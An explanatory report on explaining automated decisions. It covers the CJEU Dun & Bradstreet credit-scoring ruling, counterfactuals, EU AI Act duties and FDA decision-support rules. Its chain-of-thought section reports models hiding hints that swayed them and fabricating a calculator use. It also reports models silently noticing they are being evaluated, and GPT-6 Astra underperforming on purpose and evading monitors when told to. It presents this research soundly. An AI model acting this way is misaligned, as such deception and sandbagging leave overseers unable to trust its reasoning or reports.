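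Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company had broken the GDPR. The decision was final, but Dun & Bradstreet still gave her no more information. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough, so CK sued again.

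A second court, in Vienna, had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that the explanation could be checked for accuracy.

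Checking was justified because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A clear account of the disclosed score would have sounded plausible but misrepresented the reason for the refusal, because that score could not have caused it.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if it includes a trade secret or other people's data.

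### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

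Handing over an algorithm or a formula, or describing every step of the computation, is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help a person contest an automated decision under Article 22, which she can hardly do if she does not understand the reasons for it. The phrase "equal weighting" gave CK too little information, and she probably could not have used the expert's formula by itself.

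The word "actually" matters most for CK because Dun & Bradstreet may have sent the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed her. If so, she can obtain the operator's version under her ordinary right of access to her data, and Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the two results differ.

The ruling helped her less with verification. Article 15 already lets her check that the data about her are correct, but the ruling gives her no direct way to check that the company has described its procedure truthfully. She depends for that on a court or on the data protection authority, which can demand the company's information.

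The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand how the company used her data, words that are not in the corresponding paragraph of the judgment. The difference is probably small, since an account of the procedure would include much of the same information, but a compliance officer should quote the judgment. The release also explains that the Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself. The Vienna court must apply the ruling to CK's case, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

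The scoring company owed the explanation, even though the phone operator had refused the contract, because of an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. An agency therefore cannot assume that only its client has to answer the customer.

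### Trade secrets

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring company has an understandable interest in this protection, because disclosure could let competitors copy its model and applicants learn which details to misstate.

Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot decide in advance how a person's interest in access weighs against a company's interest in secrecy. A company that believes an explanation contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It can withhold some of the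 information, but the customer should not be left with nothing.

Sending disputed information to the authority is less risky for the company than giving everything to the customer, because the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy and courts can restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary, calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still cannot demand the weightings directly from a credit agency. The judgment also sets no timetable for sending the information to the authority. CK had already waited more than five years from her first court victory to the ruling.

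A company that claims secrecy therefore needs two consistent accounts of the same decision, a short one for the customer and a complete one for the authority. If the company never recorded how it produced the score, it has nothing to submit to the authority, even if its claim to secrecy is valid.

### Explaining a score by what would change it

According to paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain CK's profile by telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. SmarterArticles traces the popularity of such explanations to a 2018 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

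Suppose a model gives the score *f(x)* to a person with data *x*, and the pass mark is *t*. A counterfactual explanation is a changed set of data *x′* that would pass. Companies usually look for the smallest such change:

minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′)* ≥ *t*

Here *d* is a measure of how far apart the two sets of data are.

The refused loan applicant with a low income and high card use scored 30 against a pass mark of 55. Either a good income or low card use would have raised her score to 60, so the lender can give her two counterfactuals.

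She could not have worked this out from the Shapley values, which assigned 20 of her lost points to each factor, although removing either one alone recovers 30. Adding 20 to her score gives 50, so she would wrongly expect a second refusal after paying off her cards. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the counterfactual.

A counterfactual is also easier to test than an attribution, because the lender can run the changed application through the same version of the model and see whether it scores 60.

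#### Choosing among counterfactuals

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to disclose. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes. Even with two factors, the "smallest" change depends on how the company measures size.

Suppose the applicant earns €24,000 and has borrowed 90% of her card limits, and the model counts an income of €30,000 as good and card use of 50% as low. She needs either to earn €6,000 more or to cut her card use by 40 percentage points. If incomes among the lender's customers typically vary by €12,000 and card use by 20 points, the income change is half the typical variation and the card change is twice it. On that measure, the higher income is the closer counterfactual. But she may be able to pay down her cards within a year, while a 25% pay rise may be out of reach.

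Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. CK's expert listed date of birth and sex among the data behind the score, but learning that she would have passed if she were ten years older would not help her get a phone. Other changes affect more than one factor. If the loan applicant takes a better-paid job, a model that also counts time with the current employer might lower her score because she has only just started there.

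An explanation that leaves out everything the customer cannot change may help her get accepted next time, but it could also omit what she needs to contest the refusal. If CK would have passed the credit check had she been a man, knowing this would not help her get accepted, but it may be the best evidence that the decision was unlawful. A company that discloses only the changes a customer can make could hide this fact from her without stating anything false.

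A single counterfactual may also be too little to satisfy the judgment itself. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and "you would have passed with an income of €30,000" mentions only one item. The Court of Justice wrote that the national court "could" accept this kind of explanation, so it did not guarantee that every counterfactual is enough. A list of the data used and one or two counterfactuals would be safer and still fit on a page.

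### When three companies hold the evidence

CK's case involved a phone operator and a scoring company. Often a third company supplies the model. Telling a customer accurately why she failed the credit check and what would have changed the result may require information from all three.

| Company | What it may be the only one to hold | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone operator | The pass mark on that date, and whether an employee could overrule the score | Which changes would have reversed the refusal, and whether a machine decided alone |
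| Scoring company | The customer's data on that date, their source, and the score it sent | Whether the data were wrong, and whether the explanation is about the right score |
| Model supplier | The version of the model and its settings | Whether the same data would produce the same score again |

The pass mark is easy to overlook. Suppose the operator uses the scores from the loan example and raises its pass mark from 55 to 65 in March. A customer it refuses in April with a score of 30 would need both a good income and low card use to pass, because either alone would bring her only to 60. If the scoring company still has the old pass mark on file, it will wrongly tell her that a better income would have been enough, even though neither the model nor her data has changed.

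Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration, thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. With only the input and output, the scoring company could prove that CK received a certain score but might be unable to explain how the system produced it or to test a counterfactual.

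For each score, the scoring company should keep the customer's data, the exact score it sent and to whom, the model version, and any explanation it later gave. It can store the general description of the procedure once per version, as an audit firm does in its central record. The operator should keep the pass mark and the dates it applied, and a note of who could depart from the score. Contracts should state how long the supplier will keep old versions and how quickly it must rerun one when a customer asks. Otherwise, by the time a customer complains, the supplier may have deleted the version without breaching any duty to keep it.

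If Dun & Bradstreet had kept the profile it sent to the operator, it could have compared that profile with the one it showed CK and found the discrepancy before a court did.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, the postponed duties will apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

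| Article | Duty | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text, but see below |

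This summary of Article 12 is based on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a compliance guide, and the wording of Article 26 is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but the right period depends on the system's purpose and on other laws, including data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to the text on Cyberday.

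Keeping the logs for six months would not have been nearly long enough for CK, whose dispute was still in court years later. A company that receives a request for an explanation should stop any automatic deletion of the relevant logs until it has answered and any dispute is over.

The phrase "under its control" leaves another gap. datenschutz notizen describes log retention as a shared duty, with the provider and deployer each keeping the logs they control. If the important entries are on the servers of a company that only supplied a component, the provider and deployer may both lack them. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement is for the provider's benefit, so a phone operator or lender still has to negotiate its own.

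Logs would not show whether anyone at the deployer had exercised judgement. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. It suggests recording the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, the events that should make her intervene, and how to escalate a problem.

#### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if the system did not decide alone, so a lender whose employee reads a score and then refuses the loan may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but within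 Article 86. To describe the system's role accurately, the lender needs a record of what the employee concluded from the score and what else the employee considered. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person this right.

It is uncertain when the AI Act's right to an explanation starts to apply. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system has that status until December 2027.

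Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A literal reading would also exempt a lender from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using an older system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

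A lender would be unwise to rely much on these arguments. The Omnibus does not affect the GDPR, so a customer like CK can still request an explanation, however old the scoring system is. Consumer credit law gives borrowers a similar right. According to SmarterArticles, a revised EU directive applies from 20 November 2026 to credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if only in part. Borrowers can ask for an explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision.

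### Whether the explanations inform anyone

Several researchers argued in 2026 that companies can satisfy these laws with explanations that tell people almost nothing. SmarterArticles reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also describes a review that found that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

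*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds, more specifically, that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting a decision. It distinguishes contesting from recourse, which means taking steps to get a better result, such as paying off a loan. A person who contests a decision needs evidence that it was wrong, for instance that the company had incorrect information about her and would have decided differently with the correct information.

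A counterfactual on its own can leave a customer unaware of an error in her data, which is a serious objection to giving her nothing else. Suppose a scoring company has a customer's old address and marks her down for it, but tells her only, and truthfully, that she would have passed with a higher income. She might spend a year trying to earn more when she could have corrected the address in a day.

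Even a well-chosen explanation may be hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo's claim that people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to read algorithmic explanations correctly, and companies cannot assume the public has both. It also cites Taylor's argument that such explanations can miss what actually made the difference to a decision.

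However, a person can contest a decision without understanding most of how the system works. The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the ability to contest the decision, and did not require the company to disclose the full algorithm. To challenge the score, the customer with the old address only needs to see that address in a list of the data used. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, similarly argues that the information provided under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

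CK's own case supports this answer. One of her strongest points was that the company had shown her a very good score, although the operator had refused her because of a bad one. She could notice this mismatch without the formula, but she needed the score the operator had received and a truthful account of why it differed from the one she was shown.

The answer is weaker when the fault affects many people. If a model lowers the scores of everyone in certain districts because of old data about defaults, each customer may find her address correct and her explanation accurate. She cannot see from her own file that the same factor has lowered her neighbours' scores without good reason. An authority could find that out if it had the model, the later payment records and a year of other people's scores, like the list the Vienna expert requested.

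## Whether a language model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Someone else has to work out the reasons for a scoring model's number, but a language model can write reasons for any answer in seconds, so a firm may be tempted to file those. The tax adviser's firm already has the paragraph that came with the answer "deductible". If that paragraph correctly reported what caused the answer, the firm could give the inspector the cause as well as the legal support. Researchers have tested whether such accounts are correct mainly by changing something in a prompt and checking whether the model's account reflects the change.

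### Four texts a firm could file

Many current language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the computation because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the ones after it. A subtotal in the third line can therefore affect the answer in the tenth. But the network also does a great deal of arithmetic to choose each token, and the text does not necessarily describe that arithmetic.

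Some vendors hide the raw chain of thought and show a summary instead, often written by a second model. The answer may also include reasons, and the user can ask for another explanation later. These texts look similar once they are pasted into a file.

| Text | When it appears | Why it may misreport the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Before the answer | It can omit something that influenced the answer |
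| Vendor's summary | Alongside or after the raw text | It can also drop or reword parts of the raw text |
| Reasons in the answer | With the conclusion | They can omit what the raw text contained |
| Explanation requested afterwards | In a new reply | The model generates it when the answer is already fixed |

The raw text behind the tax answer might include the sentence "The user calls this a routine business cost, so I will treat it as one." Anyone investigating the cause of the answer would want that sentence more than any other. If a summary reduced it to "considered the nature of the payment", the adviser would not learn that her own wording had affected the answer.

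Researchers often treat chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used it also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Experiments with planted hints

A language model's chain of thought can leave out something that affected its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested for this. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the study used sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature affected the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention it. If the question had affected the answer only through the stated reasoning, the feature would have had to appear there first.

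In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied a similar design to models trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

In the experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with four options, and the model answers B. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model still answers B or switches to D, the researcher excludes the case. If it switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the answer and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the percentage of switches to C where the chain of thought acknowledges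 the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded correct-looking answers led models to exploit hints more often, but they then disclosed the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young used 498 questions from two standard tests and ran the models 41,832 times. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It hardly depended on the model's size but varied greatly with the type of hint.

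| Hint added to the question | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor who is an expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

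The two hints with the lowest rates most resemble ordinary professional prompts. An adviser might easily type "as you said last week, this is deductible" or "the partner thinks this is deductible", but is much less likely to paste in a stolen answer key.

#### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

For the figures above, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, so a passing mention was not enough. A second method first searched the text for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges. With that method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%.

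Nearly every chain of thought in which the professor's opinion had changed the answer mentioned him, but the judge found that the reasoning relied on him in only about half of them. The model might note his view, say it would work the problem out independently, and then argue for his answer. Someone reading this on file would probably believe that the model had considered his opinion and checked it.

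A firm should not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three causes for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the vendor may have updated the model, and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

The hint may also not have caused some of the switches where the reasoning doesn't mention it, because a model can change its answer for other reasons. A sixth hint, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. With that hint, 186 of 5,976 answers changed, about 3%. If 186 of the 650 switches under the "earlier conversation" hint were coincidences too, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 50% of the remaining 464 cases, instead of 35.5% of all 650. That is still far too low for a reader to conclude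 that a hint had no effect because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

The experiment also has limits that recalculation cannot remove. It used exam questions with one right answer, and the hints always pointed to a wrong one. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to professional work, a model may be least likely to acknowledge a suggestion when it is correct. The model would then seem to have independently confirmed the partner's view when it had only repeated it.

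The models Young studied date from 2025 and early 2026, so they include fairly recent systems but not the strongest commercial ones of late 2026. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model had the higher rate. This gives some reason for optimism, but two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

#### What remains in the final answer

Young also searched the raw reasoning and the final answers for words connected with each hint. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. The gap appeared in all 12 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

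He interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A more mundane explanation is that multiple-choice answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice. Either way, a firm that records only the answer loses most of the references to the hint.

The difference matters when someone uses the text to judge whether a prompt swayed the answer. Suppose an adviser typed her own opinion into the prompt for 1,000 tax files, and the opinion changed the answer in 250 of them. Suppose also that the saved text never mentions an opinion that had no effect. If the raw reasoning discloses 69.7% of influential opinions, 826 files would contain no mention, and the opinion would have changed the answer in 76 of those, or 9%. If the final answers disclose 28.6%, 929 files would contain no mention, and the opinion would have changed the answer in 179 of those, or 19%. A reviewer who had read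 nothing would have estimated 25%, so she would learn very little from finding no mention in a final answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the computation between the two. It uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Unlike SHAP, which covers only the inputs, these diagrams are meant to show the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output.

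Making a graph takes five steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original. A single unit in the original network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The replacement uses about 30 million "features" instead, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt through both models. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add a correction, called an error node, which nobody can interpret. They copy from the original the pattern of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.
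3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and delete the features and links that contribute little.
4. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, give the feature a label, and group similar ones by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace one of the groups, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

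The fifth step matters most as evidence of a cause. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

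For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as a number near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the graph contained no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process of adjustment.

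The explanation misdescribed how the model reached 95, but it adequately supports the answer, because the school method does give 95 and anyone can check it by hand. An auditor who needs to know whether a total is right could use the explanation. It would mislead a programmer trying to find out why the model sometimes adds wrongly, because the programmer would look for a carrying step that does not exist.

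#### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A second arithmetic example is more worrying for a professional file. The researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although the model cannot calculate that cosine directly. In one version it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggested it was guessing.

In another version, the prompt included the user's own result, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so that the next line of working would come out at 4. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the working changed to match it. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, and included a similar suggestion, the model got the right answer every time.

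Both texts look like a calculation that leads to a result. A client's expected profit or a partner's preferred valuation could have the same effect as the suggested 4. Recalculating the intermediate figures protects against this, since any calculator would show that 0.8 is not the cosine of 23,423.

#### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. The method copies the attention pattern without explaining it, so it could not show why the model had used the suggested answer of 4.

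One of their cases is close to a real professional decision. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. This is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features contributed to the original answer in this one case.

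A different patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. That question would help distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them. A doctor with that graph on file would still not know why the model suggested the question.

Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since replicated and extended the work. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping that people had done by hand, and tests this on questions about state capitals. Automation could make graphs practical for routine use, but those questions are much simpler than one about a contract. A tax firm that uses a model through a vendor's website also has no access to the model's internal numbers, so only the vendor could draw the graph.

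### The part of the computation a model can put into words

A language model may be unable to give a complete verbal account of its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) used a newer technique to provide evidence that language models hold a small set of internal representations they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing they cannot report.

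Each layer of a network holds a long list of numbers, *h*, at each position in the text. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* affects the numbers in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of sensitivities, *J*. They could then score every token in the model's vocabulary:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

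Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* converts final-layer numbers into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that *h* makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens because a table of sensitivities is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

The lens showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. For instance, it showed that a model had detected a bug in the code it was reading. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" when a model had detected that it was being evaluated but had not written so. The model's written reasoning had therefore left out something that the model could have put into words.

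The same study also gives written reasoning some support. When the researchers suppressed these reportable representations, the models still wrote fluently and understood their input but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Models seem to use concepts they can name to solve hard problems, which makes it more plausible that their written reasoning about such problems contains the concepts that mattered.

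Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A list such as "bug, error, wrong" also doesn't amount to a reason. It could alert a reviewer to something missing from the text, but she would then have to investigate the code herself.

### When the written steps do the work

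METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected to the conclusion that unfaithful reasoning text is useless. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it accepts that nobody can take everything in the text at face value, but asks whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor a model. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. People who do long division on paper don't record everything they think, but they use the figures they write down.

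According to PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, a short summary of METR's research, models' written reasoning was almost always faithful when a task was complex enough to require it. METR built a detector that could usually identify when a model had used a clue, even if the reasoning was unfaithful.

This fits the hint experiments fairly well. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, so it can leave the professor out of its stated reasoning. If the hint were a difficult puzzle, the model would have to work through the puzzle somewhere to use it, and the easiest place is in its written reasoning.

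The tax file could contain both kinds of task. If the adviser also asks the model to divide the £60,000 among three warehouses using forty delivery records, the model will probably have to write subtotals, and those subtotals will determine the final figures. But it can call the payment "routine" in one word, without writing any intermediate steps. The text may then be a good guide to how the model divided the money but a poor guide to how it classified the payment, and the classification determines whether the company can deduct it.

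Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps by deleting them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures, for 16 models, how often removing a step changes the answer and how often a single step is enough to recover it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time, so most steps seemed to matter little. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, and a single step was almost never enough to recover it. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, the figure was only 24%.

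A step can contribute to a conclusion and still have low necessity. If two steps support the same conclusion, deleting either one changes nothing, as with the loan applicant whose missed payment and collection each hid the effect of the other. High necessity, in turn, doesn't show where a step came from. The line "the cosine is 0.8" was necessary for the final answer of 4, but it came from the suggested answer.

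A firm can sometimes arrange for the written steps to be the ones that produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into computer code, and an ordinary program then runs the code to get the answer. For the warehouses, the code would show how the delivery records produced each amount, and a reviewer could rerun it. She would still have to check that the model had translated the question correctly, and the method does not work for questions that nobody can reduce to code, such as whether a cost is routine.

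### GPT-6 Astra and the legibility of reasoning

Whether chains of thought remain informative depends partly on how companies build their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect behaviour they need to know about. It differs from faithfulness because the reasoning can be accurate as far as it goes and still leave out a fact the reader needs.

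OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, which would agree with METR's view.

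The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which was significantly lower at most output lengths. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's inference, since a long text is not necessarily a difficult one, but it means that a firm should not trust a chain of thought just because it runs to several pages.

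These results may not apply to a tax file, because the testers had mostly told Astra to evade monitoring, which the adviser would not do. The decrease also does not measure how often an ordinary answer fails to mention that her wording influenced it. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results do show that a company can release a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to read, so a firm cannot assume that the evidence in its logs will improve with each upgrade.

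The design of future models could make this worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

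### Using the text in a decision record

The paragraph in the tax file is useful as a list of claims to check, even if it is unfaithful. It makes at least four claims: the provision covers this kind of payment, the first case has similar facts, the second case supports the same result, and the payment is routine. The adviser's notes on each claim become part of the rationale. The audit regulator suggests including the references in a tool's chain of thought, and an auditor can treat them in the same way.

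The raw reasoning can also suggest a cause. If it mentions "a routine business cost", the adviser knows which phrase to investigate. If it does not, she has learned little, because models in the experiments failed to mention many of the hints that influenced them. She can run the erasure test on the phrase in both cases. If the model answers "deductible" in 19 of 20 runs with the phrase and 8 of 20 without it, her wording had a large effect, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

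It would help a later reader if the firm noted whether the "model's reasoning" it saved is the raw chain of thought or a vendor's summary of it. A reviewer who finds no mention of the adviser's opinion should conclude even less from that omission in a summary than in the raw text. The firm should save the raw text where the vendor makes it available.

An explanation requested two years later, when the inspector writes, may contain a useful new argument, which the firm can check like any other. But the adviser did not have that explanation when she signed the letter, so it cannot show what she relied on. The addition example also gives a reason to doubt that the explanation describes what the model did.

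A generated explanation is not enough when the law requires a decision-maker to state the actual cause of a decision. If a US lender asked a language model why it had refused an applicant and copied the reply into the notice, the lender would have no good basis for claiming that the notice listed the factors "actually considered or scored".

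## Clinical decision support and the doctor who must check it

The reasons a language model gives for an answer can help a reader check it, even if they misstate what caused the answer. US law relies on a similar idea when it exempts some programs that recommend diagnoses or treatments from regulation as medical devices, partly because they let a doctor review the basis for each recommendation. But in experiments where the advice was wrong, doctors who could see its basis often followed it anyway. A note in a patient's file that a clinician reviewed an output is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it.

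### The independent-review condition

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. It ranges from a warning that two drugs interact to a ranked list of treatments for one patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of this software, and often requires developers to get clearance or approval before they sell a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device.

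The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised twice in January 2026, explains how the agency reads that exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
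3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. Its developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Suppose a patient has frequent migraines. Her doctor uses a program that reads the electronic record and ranks preventive drugs, with propranolol first and amitriptyline second. Propranolol can be dangerous for people with asthma. The patient has asthma, but the diagnosis is in an old paper letter and not in the electronic record. The program seems to meet the first three conditions, because it uses ordinary medical information to give a doctor a list of options. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what it shows the doctor.

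### What the software should show

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The agency also recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the method, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the method suits her patient. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data.

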